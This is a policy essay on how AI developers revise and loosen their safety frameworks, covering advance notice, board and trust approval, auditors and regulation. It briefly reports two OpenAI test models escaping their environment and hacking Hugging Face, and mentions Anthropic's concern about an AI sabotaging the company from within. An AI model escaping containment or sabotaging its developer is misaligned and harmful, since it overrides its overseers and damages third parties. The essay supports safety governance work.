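The most serious objection to making loosening harder is that delay and paralysis can reduce safety as well as cost money. Evidence that a threshold is in the wrong place often emerges only when a model gets near it, and may still be unclear then. Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. According to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months later, even after a well-resourced randomised trial. In such a "grey zone", the probability that loosening is right could stay between 0.5 and 0.9 for years. A rule that required a probability of at least 0.91 would keep the threshold in place all that time, even if it was in the wrong place.

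Revision can be slow even without a special procedure. In February 2025, Karnofsky began pushing for what became Version 3.0, and Anthropic published it a year later. He wants revision to involve some difficulty, but less than there was in that case. He thinks "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but not hard to change every policy for any reason.

A procedure designed to keep thresholds strict could also lead developers to set looser ones in the first place, if they expect later loosening to be difficult. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if he had thought of later loosenings as inherently dishonourable, as many critics do. The decision rule gives the same result. A mistaken tightening does more harm if a developer cannot easily undo it. If that harm rises from 1 to 4, with L still at 10, the bar for tightening rises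 from 0.09 to 0.29.

Counting the safety costs of delay in D partly answers this objection. For some thresholds, those costs will be large enough to lower the bar for loosening, or even to make loosening easier than tightening. But a developer that wants to loosen a threshold gains from a high estimate of D, so others should estimate it too. Late evidence justifies a quick procedure, but it doesn't justify giving the developer more discretion, because it arrives when the pressure is greatest.

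Suppose that keeping a needless threshold for a year does harm D = 1. Delaying a justified loosening for a ten-week review then does about 0.2 of harm. Stopping the mistaken loosening in the earlier example prevents 1.75 of harm, the difference between 2.5 and 0.75. The review would prevent more harm than it caused if it stopped one such mistake for every eight justified loosenings it delayed.

That calculation assumes that the reviewers judge well and finish on time. Reviewers may be too cautious, since people are more likely to blame them for a catastrophe than for a delay. With L = 10 and D = 1, a wrong refusal does at most 1 unit of harm a year, while a wrong loosening can do 10. With L = 1 and D = 3, the wrong refusal is the more harmful mistake, and overcautious reviewers could do more harm than an overconfident developer.

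## What would advance public notice add to present disclosure duties?

Perhaps the mildest way to make loosening harder is to require a few weeks' notice before it takes effect, because notice gives nobody the power to refuse the change. Tightening could still take effect at once. Present disclosure duties let a developer change its framework first and tell a regulator or the public the same day, or days or weeks later. A revision that Anthropic made in May 2025 shows how much the order can matter.

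### The May 2025 change

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic relaxed its ASL-3 standard for protecting model weights from theft. The standard no longer required protection against insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised. Previously it had excluded only insiders who were both. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it had deployed under the standard.

Anthropic's reason, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that the threats behind ASL-3 did not call for protection against either group. For chemical, biological and similar weapons, the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's restrictions across many requests, was more likely than theft to cause this. Few employees could steal the weights, so they made little difference to the risk. The other threshold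 that called for ASL-3 security concerned AI able to do the work of an entry-level researcher. For that threshold, Anthropic mainly feared that an AI system would sabotage the company from within, which requires no theft.

The day after the release, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the change in his thread of short posts, *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, and doubted that it was as minor as Anthropic suggested. Anthropic counted insiders as sophisticated if they had access to "systems that process model weights", but it had not explained the phrase or said how many employees had such access. They might be a large share of the technical staff. ASL-3 still required the company to withstand criminal groups, but these groups often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that cannot withstand its own employees may not withstand them either. Employees would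 also lose an easy way to judge security, which is to ask how they would steal the weights themselves.

Greenblatt also disputed the reasons, arguing that thieves might take a valuable model for another purpose and that copies could then spread to people who wanted weapons. A less careful developer could also use a stolen model to speed up its own research. In addition, ASL-3 security had to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, including models far more capable than Opus 4.

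Greenblatt's last objection concerned timing. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could not rule out that a model needed it. He questioned why Anthropic would lower the standard a week before the release if its security already met the old one. He suspected that its security fell short and that Anthropic might therefore have breached its own policy before 14 May. He had no proof, and he listed innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that cost too much to keep up, or an extra security check might have found a gap late on.

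Anthropic's statement on the release doesn't settle whether its insider defences met the old standard. The company described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, and said it would keep improving its defences against "more sophisticated insider threats". Those defences were therefore unfinished, but they may still have met the standard. Anthropic also called its use of ASL-3 a precaution, but its policy required the standard for as long as the company could not rule out the need for it.

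Greenblatt wrote that a period of weaker security for Opus 4 was not "that big of a deal". He also thanked Anthropic for publishing and explaining its changes, and said that most other companies had worse policies.

Three days later the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt replied in the same thread that a late change can be honest. A company that understood the risks well in advance would have no reason to lower its bar at the last minute. But if the risks become clearer only as the model gets closer, an unbiased company could reasonably conclude that a lower bar is enough. He accepted that a biased company would do the same and that outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart.

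Greenblatt answered that much of the value of a published policy comes from letting people comment on it beforehand and press for something better. He wanted people to regard late weakening as somewhat bad by default, especially without a good explanation, but he did not want to forbid it. Cotton-Barratt was fairly sympathetic and suggested that companies set a period for public comment before a change takes effect, adding that "even a short period could be some value add."

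The two disagreed about how suspicious to be of a late change but proposed similar remedies. This is the main attraction of advance notice, since the rule applies without anyone first having to establish a company's motives.

### What thirty days would have changed

Suppose Anthropic's policy had required thirty days' notice of any loosening. With publication on 14 May, the old standard would have stayed in force until 13 June, 22 days after the actual release of Opus 4. Anthropic would have had four ways to proceed:

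- It could have released the model on time and met the old standard until 13 June.
- It could have held the release until 13 June.
- It could have used interim measures. According to a passage that Zhu quotes, the policy had since October 2024 let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve measures that were faster or simpler than the ASL-3 standard but gave the same level of assurance.
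- It could have proposed the change by 22 April, so that the new text was in force on the day of the release.

The last would have been demanding but possible. Anthropic had already acknowledged, when it launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that models might soon need ASL-3 protections. A notice period would have given the company a reason to check early whether its security would be ready.

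If Anthropic was right about insiders, the rule would have cost it up to 22 days of sales or required some extra security work, with no gain in safety. If Greenblatt was right, the rule would have provided 22 days of better protection and a chance to argue for keeping it. Anthropic could still have ignored every comment and lowered the standard on 13 June. Most of the benefit would probably have come from raising earlier the questions that Greenblatt could ask only after the release: how many employees the new exclusion covered, what had prompted it, and why the company believed it had been in compliance.

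In an earlier change, on 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had developed models at the level below. Thirty days' notice would have delayed the change only until 30 April, three weeks before the release of Opus 4. To keep the commitment in force at the release, the notice period would have had to exceed 52 days.

A waiting period also gives developers a reason to put off deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold if they expect a looser standard in a month. Greenblatt considered whether Anthropic reached its ASL-3 decision only after the policy changed, and wrote that delaying tests until a revision lowers the bar would be "especially bad". To prevent this, the rule could also bar a developer from applying a looser standard to any model that had finished its main training run when the developer gave notice. This would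 have covered both of the 2025 changes if Opus 4 had finished that run by the end of March. However, a mistaken standard would then keep applying to such a model for as long as the company used the model.

### What developers must disclose now

The table lists the main duties. Its last column applies each deadline to a change that took effect on 14 May 2025, although none of the first four rules applied then.

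| Rule | Who learns of a change | Deadline | What they receive | Latest date in the May 2025 case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The public | Within 30 days of a material modification | The modified framework and a justification | 13 June |
| New York's RAISE Act | The public | No barrier to weakening, according to Gallagher | A framework, which the developer must also follow | – |
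| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office | Within five business days | The update, with a changelog of how and why the framework changed | 21 May |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Board members, then the public | Publication within 30 days of a material update | A changelog with changes and justifications | 13 June |
| Anthropic's RSP | The public | On or before the effective date | The new version, with differences recorded in a changelog | 14 May |

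Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of SB 53 that deals with frameworks, a large developer that makes a material modification to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days afterwards. Thirty days' advance notice would instead require publication before the change takes effect. In the May 2025 case, both periods would have ended on 13 June. Advance notice would have prevented the weaker standard from applying before that date. SB 53 would have allowed the developer to apply it immediately and disclose it as late as 13 June, after it had been in force for a month and Opus 4 had been on sale for three weeks.

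The statute does not define "material modification", as Zhu points out, so the developer makes the first judgement about whether the duty applies. The statute also requires a yearly review. A developer must describe in its framework how it will revisit and update the framework, including what triggers an update, and must comply with what it has written. Advance notice could therefore become binding without new legislation, because a developer that wrote a notice period into its framework would, on the face of the text, be legally required to follow it. If the notice requirement also applied to its own removal, the developer would have to give notice before dropping it.

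OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the two best-known frameworks, use separate documents to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the one it keeps under the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the RSP, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. A developer with two documents can loosen the more detailed one and apparently owe California no justification, as long as the legal one stays the same.

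Changes to Anthropic's compliance framework, the legal document, have so far roughly followed changes to its RSP. The company rewrote the RSP's threshold for automated research on 2 April 2026 and revised the matching tier in the compliance framework on 8 June, according to the changelog that Zhu reproduces. It rewrote the threshold again on 8 July and updated the compliance framework on 24 July. An attentive reader could have treated each RSP change as advance notice of the change to the legal text, 67 days ahead in the first case and 16 in the second. Neither document requires Anthropic to change the RSP first.

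Anthropic has weakened its voluntary promise to publish policy changes before they take effect. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post from October 2024, quotes the two earliest versions. In 2023 the company promised to note any updates in the document "before they are implemented", and in October 2024 it promised to update the public version "before any changes take effect". The July 2026 text allows publication "prior to or on" the effective date. None of the changelog entries for the seven versions after October 2024 mentions the new wording. Anthropic most likely introduced it in the complete rewrite of February 2026, because that entry lists no individual changes and refers readers to a separate post. The practical loss is small, since no version set a minimum interval and publishing an hour ahead would have satisfied the old promise. But adding a number of days to the old wording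 would have created a notice period.

California may revise SB 53 for other reasons. In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to have developers monitor those models for serious incidents (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request also covers cybersecurity during development, but would not change the thirty-day rule for revised frameworks.

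### What a usable notice would contain

Thirty days' notice is of little use to readers who cannot tell what will change. When OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, outsiders had no text to comment on. A notice therefore has to include the proposed wording. Readers also need some guide to it, which developers can provide in four forms.

SB 53 requires a developer to justify changes to its framework, but the justification need not identify each change. A changelog lists changes, but the developer chooses which ones to include and how broadly to describe them. The EU Code calls for an account of how and why the framework changed, but Zhu argues that a company can meet this with one line about a whole group of commitments. OpenAI's 2025 changelog omitted a new footnote under which models fine-tuned or compressed from a model below the High threshold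 will ordinarily need no further safety measures. Anthropic's October 2024 changelog did not mention that a promise to pause or delay when safeguards were not ready had become a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk".

A redline shows every change, but readers have to work out which ones matter. Anthropic's redline for April 2026 marked fifteen passages, and Zhu found that six were editorial, such as a new date. If a company rewrites the whole policy, the redline can become a long deletion followed by a long insertion. Anthropic published no redline for Version 3.0, and Zhu had to trace 69 commitments one at a time to find out what had happened to the old text.

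Zhu therefore proposes a duty to list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Zhu adds that a redline would satisfy this duty "mechanically", but this seems overstated, because a redline need not show the direction of a change. Readers can use the list to find the changes that matter and the direction of each, and use the redline to check that the list is complete.

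Some evidence suggests that a justification alone does not help much. On the strict count, developers left 60% of material changes unannounced in the three revisions Zhu could assess from before SB 53 took effect, and 67% in the five from afterwards. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few cases. The comparison is an even weaker test of the law because one of the five later revisions is Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, which is not the document Anthropic uses to comply with SB 53.

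A list that states the direction of each change also makes a developer's account easier to challenge. A company that calls a loosening a clarification has made a specific statement that others can check against the old and new texts. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. That exemption would probably protect most disputed labels, including those on changes that tighten a commitment in one respect and loosen it in another. A company that left a plain weakening off the list would find it harder to rely on the exemption.

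Even a complete list would have left Greenblatt's main questions open. In May 2025 Anthropic published a redline, named the groups it was excluding and gave a reason, which is more than most developers did for most changes. It did not tell readers how much difference the new words would make in practice. A notice that dealt with this would give, for each loosening:

- the old and new wording, and the direction of the change;
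- the people, models or situations that the safeguard will no longer cover, with a rough number where possible;
- any model, released or in testing, to which the new text will apply;
- the evidence that prompted the change, and when the developer obtained it;
- the date on which the change takes effect.

Developers should also keep earlier versions online so that readers can check the list against them. These steps would require few new procedures. Between August and November 2025, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template aligned with the EU Code and SB 53, added a changelog section where entries like these would fit.

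### Who can enforce disclosure?

California's Attorney General enforces the civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Gallagher puts the maximum at $1 million per violation and doubts that it deters anyone. She notes that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly nearing $20 billion a year in early 2026, enough to cover the maximum penalty in about 26 minutes. The penalty may still help enforce a duty to publish a list, because publishing one takes little effort and a public finding of breach would be embarrassing. It is less likely to make a company hold back a major model for three weeks.

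In Europe, the AI Office receives each update directly. Zhu points out that it therefore already has the information to work out how much of each revision a Code signatory's own account leaves out. The public is guaranteed less information, because signatories need only publish summaries of their frameworks, and only where necessary.

Anthropic is mostly responsible for enforcing its own promises in the RSP. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer could easily compare the date of a revision with the date it was published. But neither the staff nor the reviewer can order Anthropic to restore an earlier version.

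There have been two notable actions so far, both against OpenAI. In September 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog Gallagher writes for, argued that OpenAI might have broken SB 53 when it released its Astra models. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but the group said it had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). On 15 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

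Both disputes concern what OpenAI did or failed to publish about its models, rather than how it revised a framework. They don't settle what counts as a material modification or how full a justification must be. The Midas Project's complaint does suggest which duties outsiders can police, because it could point to a specific promise and a missing document without having to show that a model was dangerous. A notice period would also be easy to check, because anyone can count the days between publication and effect. People would instead dispute whether a change was a loosening and so needed notice.

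The remedy for late notice matters as much as who enforces it. A fine would leave the looser text in force. A stronger rule would void any loosening made without proper notice. The developer would still have to comply with the old text, and a release that met only the new text would be a separate breach.

### What notice would cost

When an existing rule is doing harm, having to wait a month to change it prolongs that harm. Anthropic's first policy required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months. The company later found that this forced its teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and in October 2024 it changed the interval to six months. A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* mentions that the most recent round of tests had overrun the old limit by three days. If Anthropic had been required to give thirty days' notice, it would have had to either hurry its tests for another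 month or breach the limit again.

Some loosenings also protect security. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share unredacted risk reports with all staff with regular clearance. It then reduced the requirement to at least 200 employees, because some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Under a notice rule, Anthropic would still have had to share any report it issued that month under the earlier requirement.

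Most justified loosenings are less urgent. In the earlier illustration, keeping a needless threshold for a year did 1 unit of harm, and stopping a mistaken loosening prevented 1.75 units. Thirty days of needless delay would do about 0.08 units of harm, so notice would be worthwhile if it stopped one mistake for every 21 justified loosenings it delayed. A ten-week review had to stop one in eight. But a reviewer with a veto can stop a mistake directly, whereas notice works only if someone spots the problem and the developer reverses its decision.

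Advance notice may also reveal information that is better kept private. A company that announces it will stop defending against some kind of insider shows attackers where to look. They would learn the same thing from publication on the effective date, but with advance notice the defence is still in place when they learn it. The extra detail in a good notice, such as the number of employees who can reach the weights, poses a greater risk. California already lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what they have removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. The same rule could apply to notices. Rivals might still infer from a notice that a new model is close, and redaction can do little to prevent that.

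Advance notice may draw few responses. Greenblatt wrote that criticism like his takes a great deal of time, and that for this reason he has concerns about AI companies that he has never published. Few outsiders have both the knowledge and a free month to do this work, so a company should not treat silence as agreement. A developer could also receive twenty serious objections and adopt its original text at the end of a thirty-day notice period without answering them.

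A duty to publish replies to the main objections before the change takes effect would make this harder, though it would take some staff time. Anthropic already accepts a similar duty for some risk reports. When a report covers a highly capable model and the public version is heavily redacted, Anthropic must give at least one outside reviewer access to a nearly complete text and ask for public comments within 30 days. The company chooses these reviewers with the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and they may publicly criticise its reasoning. They need not finish before the board and the trust consider the report, though Anthropic hopes to move towards having them finish first. A comment period on proposed loosenings would be more useful if it ended before the company made its decision.

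### Exceptions for emergencies

A notice rule needs an exception for corrections that cannot wait. A narrow one could let a loosening take effect at once if keeping the old rule for thirty days would increase the danger. The developer would publish the new rule and the reasons for it the same day, and the ordinary notice period would start then. If the developer did not complete the ordinary process within the thirty days, the old rule would return.

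The exception should seldom, if ever, cover the release of a new model. A faulty safeguard on a model already in use can do harm every day, but a company can nearly always delay a new model for a month. The difficult case is a model that people need for defence. The emergency clause in Anthropic's first policy allowed for this, provided the company consulted governments and, as far as possible, justified the decision publicly.

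In October 2024 Anthropic replaced that clause, an exception for imminent catastrophe, with a marginal-risk clause, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* also quotes. The new clause applied if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Careless competition is far more common than imminent catastrophe, so the new exception was broader. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government for regulation, but it no longer promised to consult governments before acting.

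Developers could stretch an exception in other ways. A developer that prepares its safeguards late can create its own emergency, for example by reaching a launch date before its security is ready, so the rule should exclude any urgency that the company could have foreseen. A developer could also declare a new emergency each time the last one expired. It could say that its reasons were too sensitive to publish, in which case a regulator should receive them in full on the same day. Restoring the old text after thirty days also doesn't protect against irreversible steps. If a developer used the exception to publish a model's weights, anyone who wanted a copy would already have one by the time the stricter rule returned.

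## Who should have to approve a loosening?

Advance notice leaves the decision with the company. A stronger procedure would make a loosening depend on someone else's agreement, such as that of the company's board, a trust like Anthropic's, an auditor or a regulator. Some of these already have a part in revising frameworks. Their powers range, roughly from weakest to strongest, over:

- being told: they learn of a change, before or after it takes effect;
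- being consulted: the developer must ask their opinion but may ignore it;
- reviewing in public: they publish their opinion, so the developer has to ignore it openly;
- approving: the change takes effect only if they agree;
- vetoing: they can stop or reverse a change that everyone else has approved.

Whether a veto is a stronger check than a power to approve depends on how active its holder is, because a change that needs approval fails if the holder does nothing, but one that is only subject to a veto goes through. If the holders are part-time trustees with few staff, requiring their approval may be the stronger check.

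| Power | Over changes to the framework | Over decisions about models |
|---|---|---|
| Told | EU AI Office; OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's board and LTBT, for most Risk Reports |
| Consulted | Anthropic's LTBT; OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
| Reviews in public | Nobody at either company | Outside reviewers of some Anthropic Risk Reports |
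| Approves | Anthropic's board; OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; its board and LTBT too, if the case leans on rivals' risk |
| Vetoes | OpenAI's board, after the decision | OpenAI's board, after the decision |

### Anthropic's board and trust

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the scaling policy, approves decisions about models, and proposes policy changes together with the chief executive. If a threshold would block a launch, the officer can therefore read it narrowly or propose a looser one.

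The board then approves or refuses the change. If it refuses, the old text stays in force. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), but Anthropic sets no minimum time for the consultation. The trust does not have to answer in writing, and the board does not have to explain why it disagrees. The board could therefore approve a loosening over the trust's objection without the public learning of the objection.

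The trust has more influence than this suggests, because it helps choose the board and directors may not want to lose its support. But replacing directors is slow and would be an extreme response to a change like the May 2025 footnote on insiders. The loosening would also remain in force in the meantime.

In April 2026 the trust gained new powers over Risk Reports, in which Anthropic sets out the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. According to Anthropic's revision log, the trust can now request an outside review of a report and must approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. Reviewers must know how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff.

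These powers let the trustees check management's account of a model with someone who doesn't work for management. The trustees cannot use them to have revisions of the policy reviewed, because the trust can request a review only of a Risk Report or part of one. A report has to cover changes in Anthropic's safety practices and published safety goals, but it does not have to discuss changes to the policy itself. So a reviewer might criticise a weaker security practice without examining the revision that permitted it.

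For most Risk Reports, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision and then tell the board and the trust. But if a decision to move forward relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the comparison with rivals' models, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

The right to refuse is the strongest power the policy gives the trust, but it covers a decision to proceed, not a change to the policy. If Anthropic wanted to release a model because rivals had similar ones, the trust could stop it. If Anthropic instead rewrote a threshold so that the same model fell below it, the board would only have to consult the trust. The board could even remove the trust's right to refuse, since it is part of the policy.

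Anthropic also does not specify who decides whether marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision. Its rule on redactions is clearer, because a report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust thinks so. An approval rule for loosenings could work the same way. Any of the four could declare a proposed change a loosening, and it would then need the trust's agreement. Management could no longer avoid that requirement by calling the change a clarification. Some good-faith corrections would also go to the trust, but the trust could approve them.

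### Is a second approver worth having?

Giving the trust a right to refuse would help only if the trust caught mistakes that the board missed. Suppose that 20 of every 100 proposed loosenings are mistakes. As in the earlier illustrations, a mistaken loosening does 10 units of harm and blocking a justified one does 1. With no check, the mistakes would do 200 units of harm per 100 proposals.

Now suppose the board stops 60% of the mistakes but also blocks 10% of the justified changes. It lets through eight mistakes, for a loss of 80, and blocks eight justified changes, for a loss of 8, so the total loss falls to 88. Suppose the trust must also agree, and that it is as accurate as the board and makes its errors independently. Then about three mistakes get through and about 15 justified changes are blocked, so the total loss falls to about 47.

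But if the trustees hear the same briefing as the directors and always reach the same conclusion, the total stays at 88 and the second meeting only delays the company. The trust's right to refuse would therefore be considerably less useful without its access to outside reviewers.

For some thresholds, needless strictness is the worse mistake. If a wrong loosening is given a weight of 1 and a wrong refusal a weight of 3, the weighted total of errors is 20 with no check, 32 with the board alone and about 49 with both the board and the trust. Requiring the trust's approval for every loosening would lead to worse results for those thresholds. The requirement makes more sense for thresholds where the harm would be severe and hard to reverse.

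### OpenAI's executives, lawyers and board

OpenAI has a separate process for each of its two frameworks. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or a delegate decides on changes after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. The company's leaders appoint the group's members and chair to renewable one-year terms. The leaders can also decide without the group, which can't "filibuster". The group can supply expertise and has a fast track for urgent risks, but it isn't independent of the people it advises.

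The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board gets "visibility" into these processes. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the framework does not require the committee to see a revision before it takes effect. A loosening can therefore stand at OpenAI without any action by the board, which is not possible at Anthropic.

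OpenAI also has looser approval requirements than Anthropic when a developer justifies weaker safeguards by pointing to the risk from its rivals. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause names no special approver, so the chief executive or a delegate can approve weaker safeguards through the usual process. At Anthropic, both the board and the trust would have to agree to a decision that relied heavily on this argument.

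Lawyers have a larger role in updating the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's legal compliance document. The Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership may propose updates. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates the framework needs. Staff then present material updates to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight".

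These rules are headed "Update and approval process", but they don't specify who must approve an update. They also don't require the presentation to come before the update takes effect, or specify what happens if the committee objects. The committee would presumably have to rely on the board's general powers. Lawyers are well placed to judge whether a new text satisfies California's statute, but less so to judge whether a weaker safeguard would still stop someone building a weapon.

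Google DeepMind's arrangements are even vaguer, because the 2025 revision of its framework removed the names of its oversight councils. If the framework doesn't identify who has to approve a loosening, outsiders can't check whether the right people agreed to it.

### What the revision records reveal about reviewers

Readers cannot tell from the companies' changelogs whether a board, trust or advisory group has ever changed or stopped a revision. Anthropic and OpenAI list the changes they made and often give reasons, but they do not record what their internal reviewers thought of the drafts.

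Outside readers influenced one revision without having any formal power. After Anthropic published Version 3.0 in February 2026, readers pointed out two unclear passages, and Anthropic rewrote both in April. By then the original text had been in force for five weeks, so the comments led to a correction but did not prevent the revision. Comments also do not necessarily make a policy stricter, since Zhu coded most of the April changes as weaker.

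Board approval can also be too slow for some decisions. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its dangerous-capability tests in advance because, according to its changelog, its most accurate tests changed so often that having the board approve them beforehand was impractical. This is a good reason to limit formal approval to thresholds and required safeguards, which change less often. But a developer could then loosen a threshold without approval by changing the tests behind it. Outside reviewers of the Risk Reports could still catch this afterwards.

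### Auditors

Most audits of AI companies check whether the company did what its framework required, so loosening the framework makes them easier to pass. Anthropic's yearly outside review, for example, does not judge substantive outcomes. The reviewer could confirm that the board approved a revision and consulted the trust, but would not judge whether either should have accepted it.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would add a check on the framework itself. Every large developer would have to hire an independent auditor each year to check compliance. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years, would also need an assessment by an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation would judge whether the framework and the company's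 practices reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh it. A developer that had loosened its framework too far could pass the compliance audit but fail this assessment.

The risk of losing their licence would give these organisations a reason to be careful. Commerce would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the organisation had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. An organisation could also lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. But none of the listed grounds for revocation concerns needless strictness, so an organisation that objected to an honest repair would run little risk of losing its licence.

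Anthropic proposed a looser system in its own draft bill, which leaked in October 2026. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), evaluators would only have to register with Commerce, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI objected that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

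Even when an auditor's fee doesn't depend on one result, the auditor still hopes for next year's contract. Who chooses the auditor may therefore matter more than who pays. The LTBT's right to approve Anthropic's outside reviewers provides modest protection, and a regulator could go further by assigning auditors to companies.

Expertise is another constraint. Anthropic calls its outside reviews an experiment, because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this work. It asks for comments within 30 days, which suggests that it thinks a useful review can be quick. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If these auditors get to know a company's systems, they could review a proposed loosening much faster than a newcomer could.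 They would need to review it before it took effect, because a yearly audit might come after the company had released several models under the looser threshold.

### Could a regulator set the thresholds instead?

Another approach is to have someone other than the developer set the most important thresholds. In a September 2026 letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked the Senate to let the government rather than AI companies set binding safety standards, and called for mandatory independent audits. The coalition argued that neither the public nor lawmakers could meaningfully tell whether companies were keeping their own commitments.

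*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes that NIST, the federal standards agency, set hazard levels with the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. Each level would require its own safeguards, as nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels already do. The agencies would publish the scale within six months, and independent examiners would work inside the AI companies.

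Access to secret information about weapons would give government experts one clear advantage over a board or a private auditor. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A trust and most auditors would therefore struggle to judge a proposal to loosen a nuclear threshold.

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues, but they differ in how much control they would give the government over safety standards. The table adds Anthropic's draft for comparison.

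| Proposal | Who controls the standard | Who evaluates models | How the government stops a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | The government sets safety standards | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary blocks its release |
| MONITOR Act | The government approves each advanced model | Independent verification organisations | It withholds approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | It uses its power to block dangerous models |
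| Anthropic's October draft | The law fixes the level of harm that justifies blocking | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Commerce asks a federal court |

The SAFE AI Act would most clearly give an official body power over thresholds. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as a floor that states could build on. A company could still loosen its own framework, but its models would have to meet the federal standard, so the company's revision procedure would matter only for promises that went beyond that standard.

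Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called for legally required independent monitors inside AI companies. Schiff later sponsored the MONITOR Act, under which an official would have to approve the release of every advanced model. That official could in effect apply a stricter threshold than the one the developer has written. But staff, rivals and the public would not necessarily learn from one model's licence what the next model must satisfy, so licensing would not replace a published threshold.

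Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, but each company would identify its own risk thresholds. Commerce would also have to write criteria for when a change to a framework is material, which would help with a problem that California's statute leaves open. The definition of a material change covers any significant change in how a company assesses, mitigates or manages catastrophic risk, and does not distinguish loosening from tightening.

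### Who checks the regulator?

A government that sets a threshold can also loosen it. An administration that wants faster AI development, or worries about losing to China, will face some of the same pressures as a company. The July FRONTIER text would require Commerce to follow the usual federal procedure for regulations, which involves publishing a proposal and taking comments. The requirement is the same for loosening a threshold as for tightening one.

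The U.S. House of Representatives text would cover models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and developers above certain levels of revenue and spending. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds by regulation, which would free some models or companies from the law, but it could not lower them. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model may need less computing power, and only Congress could lower the threshold to cover it. Any increase would have to be published at least 180 days before it took effect. These thresholds determine who the law covers rather than which capabilities are dangerous, but a similar rule for capability thresholds would be the opposite of what critics of the companies want.

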